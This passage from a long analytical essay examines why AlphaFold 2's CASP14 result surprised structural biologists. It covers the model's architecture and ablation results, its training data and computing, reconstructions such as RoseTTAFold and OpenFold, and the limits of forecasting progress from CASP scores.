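People's actions before the announcement are better evidence of what they expected, because those actions did not depend on memory or on the wish to say something memorable. Experienced assessors took the possibility of cheating seriously enough to set a special test. DeepMind's team spent days looking for a fault in its data. A student committed a doctorate to the problem. All of these people behaved as though such accuracy was unlikely so soon. Moult's remark also has some written support, because the 2019 overview he co-authored called X-ray accuracy "still a long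 way" off.

At least one person close to the work had been confident for years. In March 2016, a documentary crew filmed Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, telling a colleague that the company could solve protein folding: "I am sure we can do that now." He gave no date or measure of success, and people repeat remarks like this only when they come true.

Later accounts tend to exaggerate the surprise. Saplakoglu (2024), in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, writes that progress at CASP came in "baby steps" and that researchers had "little reason to think that 2020 would be any different". That overlooks the large gains of 2016 and 2018. She also describes AlphaFold 2 as five times better than its closest competitor, but no comparison of GDT_TS supports this. Even on CASP's ranking, which rewards models for standing out, *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic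 phasing by molecular replacement* puts AlphaFold 2's score at two to three times those of the runners-up.

AlQuraishi's account also changed. In December 2020, he wrote that structure predictors were the most united in accepting the advance, and that opinion was more mixed further from the field. He later told Saplakoglu that he had been "in shock" and that "a lot of people were in denial". The earlier account is more reliable on this point, though both could be true if the denial lasted only a few hours or came mainly from outsiders.

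One of Saplakoglu's anecdotes, however, suggests that some insiders were ready to believe in a sudden solution six years before it came. In 2014, two of the Baker group's models were so accurate that a CASP assessor thought Baker might have solved the problem.

### Whether the problem was solved

The organisers qualified their claim from the start. CASP's press release said that the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins", and Moult told Scientific American that it was solved "in some sense". DeepMind's headline, "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", left out these qualifications, as did many news reports.

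Most objections were about what "solved" covered. The Oxford student accepted that AlphaFold 2 had solved structure prediction for a very large number of proteins, but not that it had solved the folding process. The student also called the solution general but not universal, because it had failed on some targets and CASP's targets do not represent every kind of protein. Lupas and colleagues likewise considered structure prediction solved for most proteins that fold, but not the wider problem.

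AlQuraishi defended the word by defining it. He judged that AlphaFold 2 could predict an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time, given related sequences. To him this answered the scientific question of whether anyone could find a way to do it. Complexes, unusual amino acids and other special cases remained, and some might take more work than the original problem, but he regarded most of them as engineering. He thought reasonable people could disagree, and partly wished nobody had used the term.

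Helliwell, who wanted the accuracy checked atom by atom, came closest to disputing it. He pointed out that about a third of all proteins contain metals, which AlphaFold 2 did not predict. However, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that at CASP14 AlphaFold 2 had correctly modelled the surroundings of zinc atoms in two free-modelling targets and of two haem groups in another protein, although the calculation included neither zinc nor haem. A biologist still could not tell from the models which metal belonged there.

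On Twitter, some people said they would take notice when the error fell to 0.2 Å. AlQuraishi replied that many uses in biology need only 3 or 4 Å, but agreed that AlphaFold 2 was not yet accurate enough for much of drug design. Knowing which parts of a model to trust mattered more to other users. AlphaFold 2 estimated its own error at each position, and the organisers scored these estimates at 0.91 out of 1.

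These critics disagreed about whether a GDT_TS above 90 on most single proteins was enough to call the problem solved. None of them claimed that the CASP scores were wrong.

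## Experiments on what made AlphaFold 2 accurate

AlphaFold 2's gain in accuracy over AlphaFold 1 came mainly from its new method, although the last part of the gain also took a great deal of computing. AlphaFold 2 was trained on almost the same experimental structures as AlphaFold 1, and other groups later reproduced much of its accuracy with fewer structures or less computing. A forecaster in 2018 could have projected the growth of sequence databases, known structures and computing power, but not the arrival of a new method.

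### How AlphaFold 2 worked

AlphaFold 2 took as input the target's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and any available templates. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two stages. The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, extracts information about which amino acids lie near each other. The structure module turns this information into atomic coordinates.

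AlphaFold 1 used only a statistical summary of the alignment. For each pair of positions, its network received 484 numbers describing which amino acids tend to occur together, plus one for the overall strength of the link (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020, *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*). Such a summary can show that positions 10 and 50 vary together, and that positions 50 and 90 do, but not whether the same related proteins carry all three changes.

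AlphaFold 2 kept the alignment itself, as a grid with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. It processed the grid with attention, in which a network calculates how much information each item should draw from every other item. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi suggested that the network could therefore learn to ignore unrelated sequences included in the alignment by mistake, and could detect patterns involving more than two positions. AlphaFold 1's network instead combined information about each pair of amino acids with information about nearby pairs, so information about distant parts of the chain had to pass through many layers.

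The Evoformer keeps a second grid, with a cell for each pair of amino acids. In every block, the alignment grid updates the pair grid, and the pair grid adjusts the attention within the alignment. Tentative evidence that two positions are close can therefore change what the network extracts from the alignment next. In AlphaFold 1, information flowed only one way, from the alignment statistics to the predicted distances.

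The network updates the pair grid in triangles. If amino acids A and B are 5 Å apart, and B and C are 6 Å apart, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. DeepMind connected the three pairs so that the network could learn how they constrain one another, but did not impose this rule. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that many groups, including his own, had been trying to enforce such geometric limits mathematically.

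AlphaFold 1's network predicted only distances and backbone angles, and a separate calculation found a chain that fitted them. AlphaFold 2's structure module produces coordinates directly. It represents the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid triangle, places all the triangles at the same point, and then moves and rotates them into position. Neighbouring triangles can separate as they move, so the network can correct one part of the chain without moving the rest. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains.

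Because the coordinates came from the network itself, DeepMind could train every step, from the alignment onwards, to reduce the error in the final structure. In simplified form, the main measure of that error was

error = average over all k and i of min(d_ki, c)

Here d_ki is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i after lining up the two structures on amino acid k, and c is a cap that limits the effect of badly misplaced atoms. A protein of 150 amino acids and 1,200 atoms gives 180,000 such distances. Repeating the comparison from every amino acid penalises a part of the chain that faces the wrong way, even if it is in roughly the right place. The measure also distinguishes a structure from its mirror image, which comparing only the distances between atoms within each structure cannot do.

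AlphaFold 2 fed its output back into the same network three more times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To follow the process, they extracted a structure after each block of each pass, 192 in all. For one CASP14 target, a bacterial transport protein, the structure was correct within the first few blocks. For the coronavirus protein ORF8, the network kept rearranging helices and strands almost to the last block. AlphaFold 1 also repeated its search, running gradient descent 5,000 times per chain at CASP13, but its distance predictions stayed the same throughout.

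DeepMind trained AlphaFold 1 only on experimental structures, but added AlphaFold 2's own predictions to its training set. An initial version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from experiments. To keep the new network from just reproducing the first one's predictions, the team gave it alignments with some sequences removed and only parts of the proteins. The team also hid or altered some amino acids in the alignments and trained the network to restore them.

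AlphaFold 2 estimated the accuracy of its predicted structure at each amino acid, and DeepMind used these estimates to choose among the outputs of five trained networks. AlphaFold 1's distance probabilities also indicated how certain its predictions were, but its first model was selected for having the lowest energy.

AlphaFold 2 made little direct use of physics. A conventional energy function removed clashes and impossible bonds from the finished model, but this did not improve its GDT score. Many in the field had expected such energy calculations to provide the final gains in accuracy.

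### Data and computing in 2018 and 2020

AlphaFold 1 was trained on a copy of the Protein Data Bank dated 15 March 2018. AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures released by 30 April 2018, less than seven weeks later, so two more years of laboratory work had added almost nothing to its training examples. That work also supplied newer templates, but these made little difference for most proteins.

DeepMind used more of the available structures to train AlphaFold 2 than AlphaFold 1. It trained AlphaFold 1 on 29,427 domains, chosen so that no two were closely related. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, put AlphaFold 2's training set at about 132,000 protein structures. Their own later collection was the same size, so AlphaFold 2's may have been smaller. Many of these proteins were close relatives, and DeepMind sampled proteins from large families less often to compensate.

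| | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest experimental structures in training | March 2018 | April 2018 |
| Experimental training examples | 29,427 domains | up to about 132,000 chains |
| Predicted training examples | none | from about 350,000 sequences |
| Hardware for training one network | 8 GPU workers | 128 TPU v3 cores |
| Training time for one network | about 5 days | about 11 days |

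The sequence data changed more. AlphaFold 2 also searched BFD and MGnify, two databases rich in sequences from soil, seawater and other environments. BFD alone covered 2.2 billion sequences. When Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without BFD, the mean score fell by 0.4 GDT points. Without MGnify it fell by 0.7, and without both it fell by 6.1. Most targets' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy dropped sharply when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and improved little beyond about 100.

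A loss of 6.1 points is about a third of AlphaFold 2's 18-point lead over the best other models of the hardest targets, although the loss may have been larger on those targets. Extra sequences cannot explain the lead, since BFD was public and several other CASP teams used it. The sequences were also not especially new, since the BFD sources that have dates are from 2017 and the MGnify release was from December 2018.

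From AlphaFold 1 to AlphaFold 2, the computing used for training grew much more than the structural data. Training one of AlphaFold 1's distance networks took about 40 GPU-days, while training one AlphaFold 2 network took about 1,400 TPU-core-days. That is 35 times as many, but the comparison is rough because the processors differ. Both systems also combined several networks, and AlphaFold 2 needed an earlier network to produce its extra training examples. In December 2020, AlQuraishi considered this a lot of computing by academic standards, but not surprising for such a problem. The hardware was not new, since Google had announced the third generation of its TPU chips in May 2018.

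AlQuraishi was puzzled by how much computing DeepMind used for each prediction, between 5 and 40 GPUs for hours or days. Most of it turned out to be unnecessary. At CASP14, the system repeated part of its calculation with different random selections from the alignment and averaged the results. Jumper and colleagues later found that without this step the network was eight times faster and just as accurate, or nearly so. It then took about a minute on one GPU to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the search for related sequences.

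Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2 that others could train, and tracked its accuracy during training. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the 50,000-hour total, and 95% after 2,500. Those 1,500 GPU-hours equal about 63 GPU-days, close to what one AlphaFold 1 network needed, though OpenFold used faster processors. The new design could therefore produce good models with modest computing. Most of the training time went into the last few per cent of accuracy, which was needed to bring good models to experimental accuracy.

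### Removing parts of AlphaFold 2

Jumper and colleagues also trained versions of the network without particular components and measured how much accuracy each version lost. They tested the versions on 87 CASP14 domains, scored by GDT, and on 2,261 protein chains whose structures were released after the training cut-off and which had templates for at most 30% of their length. They scored the chains by lDDT-Cα, a measure from 0 to 1 that compares the distances between Cα atoms in the predicted structure with those in the experimental one, without superimposing the two. Because repeating the same training produces a slightly different network each time, they compared each reduced version with the average of three complete ones.

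Jumper and colleagues concluded that a variety of mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Recycling improved accuracy markedly with little extra training time, and training on the network's own predictions also improved it markedly. The Evoformer has two ways of using triangles of residues to update its information about residue pairs. Either one alone still produced highly accurate structures, but using both was more accurate. Templates made little difference unless the alignment had few or no sequences.

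Removing invariant point attention, the part of the structure module that works directly in three-dimensional space, hardly changed accuracy as long as recycling remained. AlQuraishi found this the most striking result, because he had ranked refinement in three dimensions among the system's main innovations before the details came out. The test suggests that most of the structural information was already present before that stage.

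*Starting at Go*, a 2023 commentary, interprets these tests as showing many contributions that largely add up to the whole. This interpretation reasonably counts against a single decisive component, but the components overlap too much for simple addition. Recycling could make up for the loss of invariant point attention, and either large sequence database could mostly replace the other. Removing one component at a time therefore understates the importance of any component that has a substitute. The tests also do not show how well AlphaFold 1 would have done with one of the new components added.

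Tencent's *tFold contact prediction* describes a rival CASP14 entry, a very deep network that used a form of attention also found in AlphaFold 2. One version ranked first among 60 teams in contact prediction, with a precision of 42% on 22 free-modelling domains when scored on a list with one predicted contact per amino acid. Attention was thus already in use elsewhere in the field, but it did not bring a comparable improvement without the rest of AlphaFold 2's design.

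### RoseTTAFold, a reconstruction from outside

Baker's group began rebuilding the method before DeepMind had published it. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, started from five ideas that DeepMind had outlined at the CASP14 conference and worked out the details themselves. The ideas were to use the raw sequence alignment, replace convolution with attention, pass information between the alignment and the residue pairs, refine coordinates in three dimensions, and train the whole system on the final structure.

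David Baker's group first succeeded with a network that had two connected tracks, one for the sequence alignment and one for pairs of residues. It predicted the CASP14 targets considerably better than trRosetta, the group's earlier program, which had been the best method after AlphaFold 2. The group then added a third track for coordinates, so that the developing structure could influence the other two tracks throughout the calculation. This three-track version, RoseTTAFold, was more accurate still. Both versions were trained on the same data and used similar attention, so the improvement must have come largely from the three-track design.

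RoseTTAFold remained less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested that their hardware might be one reason, because limited memory meant they could train only on pieces totalling 260 amino acids and use only the top 1,000 sequences of an alignment. But after an hour and a half of database searches, RoseTTAFold needed only about ten minutes on one GPU to predict the backbone of a protein shorter than 400 amino acids.

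The CASP14 comparison was not blind, because the group developed RoseTTAFold after the round. The group also entered RoseTTAFold in CAMEO, a continuous test that uses structures about to appear in the Protein Data Bank. On 69 medium and hard targets from May and June 2021, RoseTTAFold beat every other server. Researchers also used its models to solve four sets of crystallographic data that could not be solved in earlier attempts, and trRosetta's models failed on all four. Within about six months of the conference, an academic group had closed much of the gap with AlphaFold 2, using public data and far less computing than DeepMind.

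### Retraining on fewer structures

OpenFold let researchers test how many known structures the AlphaFold 2 design needs. A full OpenFold training run nearly matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, reports a mean GDT_TS of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 domains from CASP15, the 2022 round. That run still depended on DeepMind's work, because in addition to known structures, its training set included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

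Ahdritz and colleagues trained the network on smaller sets that contained no predicted structures. They drew between 1,000 and 17,000 protein chains at random from the full collection and stopped the training early. In another series, they kept only some of the known folds, to separate the effect of the number of structures from the effect of their variety. They scored all the networks on the same set of recent CAMEO proteins.

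| Training set | Chains | Mean lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | above 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| Half of the available folds | – | 0.79 |
| 10% of the available folds | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of the available folds | about 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Proteins made mainly of helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Proteins made mainly of sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

When trained on the full set of experimental structures, the network peaked at 0.83 in the same early phase. Training on 10,000 random chains, less than 8% of the total, was therefore almost as good. Variety mattered more than the number of chains, since 1,000 chosen at random gave better results than 2,000 from a narrow range of folds.

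Ahdritz and colleagues point out that even the network trained on 1,000 chains exceeded AlphaFold 1's median score of 0.62 at CASP13, and conclude that the new design used data 100 times more efficiently. However, the two scores come from different proteins, and CASP selects for difficult ones. The factor of 100 also assumes that AlphaFold 1 had learned from more than 100,000 chains, whereas Senior and colleagues report 29,427 domains. A factor of about 30 would be closer, if the scores were comparable.

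#### Whether earlier data would have been enough

By the spring of 2018, the Protein Data Bank held enough structures to train AlphaFold 2, whose experimental training structures came from no later than that. OpenFold's results make it plausible that there were enough even earlier. By the end of 2015 the Protein Data Bank already held more than 100,000 structures, many of them near-duplicates but still far more than OpenFold's experiment needed.

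There are three reasons not to push the date back much further. First, a random sample of today's structures covers more folds than a collection of the same size from decades ago, and the tests with fewer folds show how much that matters. Second, the experiments with small training sets used modern alignments, which themselves contain a great deal of structural information and would have had far fewer sequences ten years earlier. Third, the fully trained OpenFold scored 0.90, well above the 0.81 to 0.83 of the early phase, and nobody has shown that 10,000 structures would be enough to reach 0.90.

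A direct test would be to train the AlphaFold 2 design only on data available at a given date. Much of that data exists in ProteinNet (AlQuraishi, 2019), a series of standard data sets that reconstruct what predictors had before past CASP rounds. No such test of AlphaFold 2 is known.

### Simpler designs since 2024

Later systems suggest that much of AlphaFold 2's machinery was replaceable. In AlphaFold 3 (Abramson, 2024), DeepMind replaced the Evoformer with a simpler module that does less processing of the alignment. It also replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step into place. AlphaFold 3 still predicted protein structures more accurately than AlphaFold 2.

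According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a 2026 review, Apple's 2025 model SimpleFold has a simpler architecture than AlphaFold's and does not use alignments to infer structures. But Apple trained it on millions of predicted structures, many of them AlphaFold 2's, as well as on experimental ones. SimpleFold therefore shows that a simpler network can learn from AlphaFold 2's output, but it is poor evidence that the same network would have worked in 2020, when those predictions did not exist.

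### How soon other groups could have built it

All these researchers knew before they began that such accuracy was possible, and most had DeepMind's full design. Their experiments show what data and computing power were enough once someone had the right method, but not that anyone could have foreseen the method in 2018 or known how few structures it would need.

AlQuraishi estimated how long academic groups would have taken to match AlphaFold 2 without DeepMind. Soon after CASP14 he said ten years, while a friend thought two. He settled on at least five or six after reading the method paper, which he credited with many conceptual advances unrelated to computing power. He did not think RoseTTAFold's rapid success counted against this estimate. He considered the Baker group's progress between CASP13 and CASP14 a better measure, and much of that progress was due to AlphaFold 1. His estimate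 is a guess, but it implies that the field would have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy in about 2026 at the earliest, close to the late 2020s that he recalled expecting in 2018.

The experiments also support his view, published that year, that progress would depend on new concepts rather than more structures. AlphaFold 2 needed several new ideas and hardly any new structures, but he had no data indicating that one team would produce all of those ideas within two years.

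## Why the scores gave so little warning

AlphaFold 2 owed its accuracy to a new method, and CASP's scores measured only finished methods, not those still in development. This limited what anyone could foresee. The most important specific reasons were DeepMind's secrecy between rounds and a dismissive reading of AlphaFold 1. In addition, intermediate measures were misleading, averages covered very few rounds, and atomic accuracy seemed far off. These explanations do not prove that the field forecast badly, because hardly anyone made a forecast precise enough to judge.

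### Two years between disclosures

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi complained that structure prediction ran on "a two-year clock cycle". Groups guarded their discoveries until the CASP results came out, learned from one another at the conference, and then went back to working separately. Machine learning groups typically shared results every few months, which gave them several chances to combine ideas in the time that CASP allowed one.

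AlQuraishi's example was the work of Xu's and Zhang's groups before CASP13. Xu's group had more informative predictions and Zhang's group had a better folding program, but the groups were competing, so nobody combined the two. He argued that together they knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold 1.

He estimated that combining them would have gained 5 points. AlphaFold 1 led the runner-up by about 8, so the combination would probably have fallen somewhat short. But CASP's organisers later made a similar complaint. In the CASP14 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but spread over many competing groups. They partly blamed research funding, especially in the United States, for encouraging small separate projects.

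Even well-connected people forecast poorly just before the results came out, while the winning team knew much more, as we would expect if secrecy caused the surprise. A few weeks before the CASP13 results, some participants were telling each other that Xu's approach would win. In November 2019, many predictions in DeepMind's internal tests were within 1.5 Å of newly published structures, a year before anyone outside the company saw such accuracy.

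However, groups did publish between rounds. Xu posted a preprint before the CASP13 results. Baker's group published trRosetta between CASP13 and CASP14, and according to the Oxford student who wrote about CASP14, it outperformed AlphaFold 1 with a smaller network. DeepMind published its AlphaFold 1 paper in January 2020 but left out the code that prepared the network's inputs. The student and several colleagues tried hard to reproduce the system and failed.

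All of these publications described the 2018 approach or improvements to it. Even if the academic groups had shared everything they knew every three months, a forecaster would have seen steady progress and little reason to expect a median above 90 in 2020. Secrecy among academic groups therefore explains their slow progress better than it explains the surprise, because the information that would have changed people's forecasts was at DeepMind.

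### Contact precision in 2020

Contact precision had risen together with the accuracy of structures in 2016 and 2018, so it was a natural measure of progress. At CASP14, structures became more accurate again but contact precision did not rise. *Assessing the accuracy of contact and distance predictions in CASP14* (Ruiz-Serra, Pontes and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top five groups averaged 64% precision on free-modelling targets, compared with 65% for the top five at CASP13. Anyone judging the field by this measure would have concluded that it had stalled.

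One reason is that the measure, which counts only each group's most confident predictions, was already near its maximum on many targets. In the CASP13 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that the best predictions for ten of the 31 free-modelling targets were already 100% correct.

The proteins were also harder to predict. About 30% of the free-modelling targets at CASP14 had very few related sequences, compared with about 10% at CASP13. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore took the best result for each target and compared proteins with similar numbers of related sequences. They apparently used longer lists of contacts for this comparison.

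| Free-modelling targets | Best precision, CASP13 | Best precision, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| Very few related sequences | 29% | 38% |
| More related sequences | 52% | 61% |
| All | 50% | 55% |

Precision rose by nine points in each group of proteins but by only five overall, because CASP14 had more of the difficult proteins. With the CASP13 mix of targets, the overall figure would have been about 59%. But harder targets may not be the whole explanation. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) used a wider set that included borderline targets and found that the best team's precision hardly changed, from 74.4% in CASP13 to 75.1% in CASP14.

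The main objection to blaming the measure is that DeepMind did not submit contact or distance predictions at CASP14, and the distance measure did register the advance when Ruiz-Serra and colleagues applied it to AlphaFold 2. In the new distance category, groups assigned each pair of amino acids to one of ten distance ranges, and the assessors averaged the precision over the ranges. The top five entrants reached 32% on free-modelling targets, while distances taken from AlphaFold 2's finished models would have scored 62%. To interpret these figures, the assessors compared distance precision with GDT_TS across all the submitted models. A precision of 32% corresponded to a GDT_TS of about 50, and a precision of 55% to a GDT_TS of 80 to 85.

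The timing also counts against this explanation. Lepore (2020), in *Evaluation of contact and distance prediction in CASP14*, presented the flat contact results on 3 December, three days after the organisers had released AlphaFold 2's scores, so these results could not have misled anyone beforehand. The latest contact figures available before CASP14 were from 2018, and they showed two large gains in a row.

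A better example of scores hiding a change of method comes from CASP13. AlQuraishi entered a network that produced a structure directly from sequence information, without predicting contacts and passing them to a separate folding program. AlphaFold 2 later did this too, but in a very different way. The idea looked weak at CASP13. For one target, AlQuraishi's network got the overall shape right but so much of the local detail wrong that its model scored 34. He also had to run its structures through Rosetta because CASP's automatic checks rejected their physically impossible torsion angles (how the chain twists around its bonds).

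DeepMind had been unimpressed by direct structure prediction too. According to Pearce and Zhang, the AlphaFold 1 team tried a similar network and found that it placed distant parts of the chain poorly, so they used it only to make short fragments. The 2018 scores were a poor test of direct prediction, because AlQuraishi's network used much less evolutionary information than its rivals, but a forecaster relying on those scores would have bet against the approach.

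Scores had lagged behind methods before. Groups tried deep networks for contact prediction at CASP12 in 2016, but the organisers saw a clear benefit only at CASP13. Kryshtafovych and colleagues called such delays common. A forecaster who wanted early warning in 2018 had to look at promising methods that still scored poorly, with no obvious way to tell which would succeed.

### Averages from very few rounds

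AlQuraishi measured AlphaFold 1 against an average gain calculated from only two numbers. The people who repeated his projection for 2022 mostly left out his warning about this, and neither he nor they gave a range of plausible scores.

A rough calculation shows how wide that range should have been. AlQuraishi's ratios imply that the best free-modelling score rose by about 2 points at CASP11, 18 at CASP12 and 18 at CASP13. The average gain, 12.7 points, would have taken the best team's median from 58 to about 71 in 2020. But three gains that differ this much are a weak basis for predicting the next one. If gains vary independently around a stable average and follow a normal distribution, the 80% range for the next gain runs from a loss of about 7 points to a rise of about 33. This gives a range of about 50 to 91 for the 2020 median. AlphaFold 2's median on free-modelling targets was 87, which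 is inside that range.

The assumptions are crude, since progress in research is unlikely to follow a normal distribution, but the calculation still shows that the recent scores did not rule out a gain as large as AlphaFold 2's. A projected score of about 70 was a reasonable central estimate, and the only mistake was treating it as reliable.

A longer baseline would not have helped either. The trend since 2006 pointed to a score in the low sixties for 2020, further from the result than the short average. The flat scores of the decade before 2012 reflected methods that the field had largely abandoned by 2018, so including them would have added data without improving the forecast.

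### AlphaFold 1 as a one-time gain

AlQuraishi had warned that "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". On this reading, the jump in the best score was a one-time gain from the arrival of an excellent engineering team, and progress would return to its usual pace while the academic groups caught up.

By CASP14 they had overtaken AlphaFold 1. There was also evidence that more engineering on the 2018 design would help little. Pearce and Zhang describe two of the best distance predictors at CASP14, one built from 50 network blocks and the other from 600. The developers of the larger network found that the extra depth improved its predictions only slightly.

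Expecting DeepMind to keep improving at the academic pace was a mistake, because a team that can test ideas faster has an advantage in every round, not just its first. The Oxford student reports that the Baker and Zhang groups each trained their CASP14 networks on about four GPUs for a couple of weeks, and estimates that DeepMind had roughly a hundred times as much computing power. An experiment that took Baker's group a month might have taken DeepMind a few hours.

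AlQuraishi had noticed this advantage in 2018, when he wrote that DeepMind would probably not have found AlphaFold 1's simple ideas without being able to try and discard so many others. The same reasoning could have led him to expect more good ideas by 2020. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he put more weight on how the company organised its work. Its researchers stayed in the same job for years, had few administrative duties and shared one goal. Eighteen of them were joint first authors of the abstract describing AlphaFold 2. Such an arrangement would be hard to sustain in a university, where students and postdocs soon move on and need credit of their own.

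Later tests of AlphaFold 2's components confirmed that it depended on several new ideas as well as good engineering. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organised CASP, wrote that DeepMind's CASP13 methods built directly on the CASP community's ideas, while at CASP14 the company used its own insights.

But in 2018 nobody outside DeepMind could have known that those insights would come. A fast team can run out of good ideas, and AlphaFold 1 did best on only about a third of the CASP13 targets. AlQuraishi saw DeepMind as a world-class team of the kind that joined the field once a decade at most, and he advised academics, especially junior ones, to consider moving to problems that depended less on engineering. He clearly expected DeepMind to remain a formidable competitor but underestimated how far ahead it would get.

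### Atomic accuracy still seemed far away

By 2018 the best groups could usually predict the overall fold but still got details wrong. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in the CASP13 overview that success with the fold had increased the focus on remaining problems, including the accuracy of X-ray structures and drug design. If this shift influenced forecasts, people should have given an early date for the fold and a much later one for the details. AlQuraishi did this, allowing about five years for the fold and, as he later recalled, about ten for the details.

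Counting only the models that reached experimental accuracy made the goal look even further away. Pearce and Zhang calculate that in the three rounds before CASP14, the top group reached that level for an average of 0% of proteins without good templates and 20% of proteins with good templates. AlphaFold 2 reached it for about 35% and 77%, respectively.

The number of models scoring above 90 barely rises until typical scores come close to 90, so it gives late warning of progress. Suppose that scores on individual targets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points. At a median of 40, about the best team's level in 2016, only 0.04% of models would score above 90. At the 2018 median of 58, 1.7% would, or an average of about half a model in a round with 32 free-modelling targets. At a median of 87, 42% would. The median would have risen by 18 points between 2016 and 2018,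 while the number of models above 90 would most likely have stayed at zero.

Many researchers also expected the last step to need a different kind of method, based on physics. For AlphaFold 2, it was largely a continuation of the earlier steps. The Oxford student recalls graphs from DeepMind's conference talk in which the network's early versions of a structure often scored 70 to 80, and a few more iterations took them above 90. The student also noted that an assessor answered "The details" when asked what AlphaFold 2 had got right that other models had not.

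Caution about the details was reasonable, however. Ten years of refinement trials had shown how hard it was to turn a good model into an excellent one, and no group had found a general way to do it. This explanation also helps explain only why people expected too little accuracy, not why even correct folds were predicted sooner than AlQuraishi had expected.

### How wrong the field was

The most informed people did not seriously misjudge whether the goal was reachable, although the explanations so far assume that the field made a serious error. AlQuraishi, the Oxford student and the researchers whose optimism *Chemistry World* reported all thought that something close to a solution was possible within years. They were wrong about the date, the accuracy or both, but judged by the score he had published, AlQuraishi was off by only two years.

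He also gave a reason why nobody could have done much better. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he distinguished engineering problems, where experts know which pieces they need, from scientific problems, where nobody yet knows how to reach a solution. He argued that a scientific problem, before the discovery, may take "a year, a decade, or a century", and he counted structure prediction before AlphaFold 2 as one. If he was right, an honest forecaster in 2018 would have spread the probability of a solution over many years and given 2020 a modest share.

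It is hard to establish whether anyone held such a view, because no structural biologist is known to have recorded a probability before CASP14. The public forecasting site Metaculus shows its question *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) beside another about whether a breakthrough in predicting protein structure would come before 2031. Even if people answered the second question before CASP14, they could have given a high probability of a breakthrough before 2031 while holding almost any view about 2020.

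Without recorded probabilities, the surprise is weak evidence of poor judgement. If one forecaster had given AlphaFold 2's result a 5% chance and another had given it 25%, the result would favour the second forecaster by only 5 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then put about an 83% chance on the second being the better guide. Someone who had good reason to trust the first ten times as much as the second should still trust the first twice as much.

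A forecaster who gave AlphaFold 2's success a 5% chance could still have been perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 5% chance happened about 5% of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Among 20 independent events with a 5% chance each, one should happen on average, and the chance that at least one happens is 64%.

The result is strong evidence only against the view that such a success was practically impossible. It favors the 25% forecast over a 0.1% forecast by 250 to 1. Some people who had thought high accuracy was decades away may have considered success in 2020 practically impossible, but "decades" could also mean that they thought it merely unlikely.

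Because AlphaFold 2 succeeded, people ask why structural biologists were surprised. If each of 40 scientific fields had a 5% chance of a similar leap in the same two years, we would expect about two to have one, even if every forecaster in all 40 were well calibrated. Historians would study those two fields and probably find plausible mistakes in both.

Even allowing for these arguments, AlQuraishi had been too confident by his own account. He wrote that he had thought he had "a pretty good handle on the problem" but could not estimate the pace of progress correctly.

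### What CASP was built to do

CASP did what its founders designed it to do very well. The opening slides for its 2020 conference list the requirements for a good test, none of which concerns forecasting future progress: many targets, many participants who each make many predictions, a gold standard to compare the predictions with, direct comparison between methods, clear measures and authoritative evaluation.

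CASP made AlphaFold 2's extraordinary result believable within days. AlQuraishi had argued in 2018 that AlphaFold 1 would have been far less convincing outside CASP. In 2020 some people on social media suspected that AlphaFold 2 had overfitted, meaning that it had learned particular known structures rather than general rules. The other groups' scores on the same proteins were strong evidence against this. For some targets, the runner-up's model scored about 20, no better than chance, while AlphaFold 2's scored almost 90. If a company had announced the same accuracy on proteins it had chosen itself, people would probably have doubted it for months.

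Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that CASP requires predictors to estimate the error at every atom of every model they submit, and assessors check those estimates against experiment. The organisers do not seem to have asked predictors what the best score would be two years later. Ninety-seven groups took part in CASP14, and asking each for a median estimate and a range would have taken very little effort. Fourteen rounds would have provided only 13 outcomes to check the forecasts against, too few to measure calibration well, but the forecasts for 2020 would have shown how many people saw a serious chance of a median score above 90.

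## How the field's forecasts after 2020 turned out

In the forecasts made after CASP14 that can be checked against later CASP rounds, structural biologists were roughly right about protein complexes and small molecules, and their clearest mistakes were too optimistic. This suggests that they were not habitually too cautious about their field. However, they had an easier task than forecasters in 2018, because by 2021 the method behind the next advance was public.

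### Forecasts made within a year of CASP14

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi predicted that complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, would be easier to solve than single chains had been, because he thought "most of the intellectual heavy lifting" was done. His main worry was that laboratories had determined only about a tenth as many structures of complexes as of single chains. He wrote that this could become a serious problem but he "wouldn't bet on it". He expected single-chain data to help, because domains within one chain pack together in much the same way as separate chains do.

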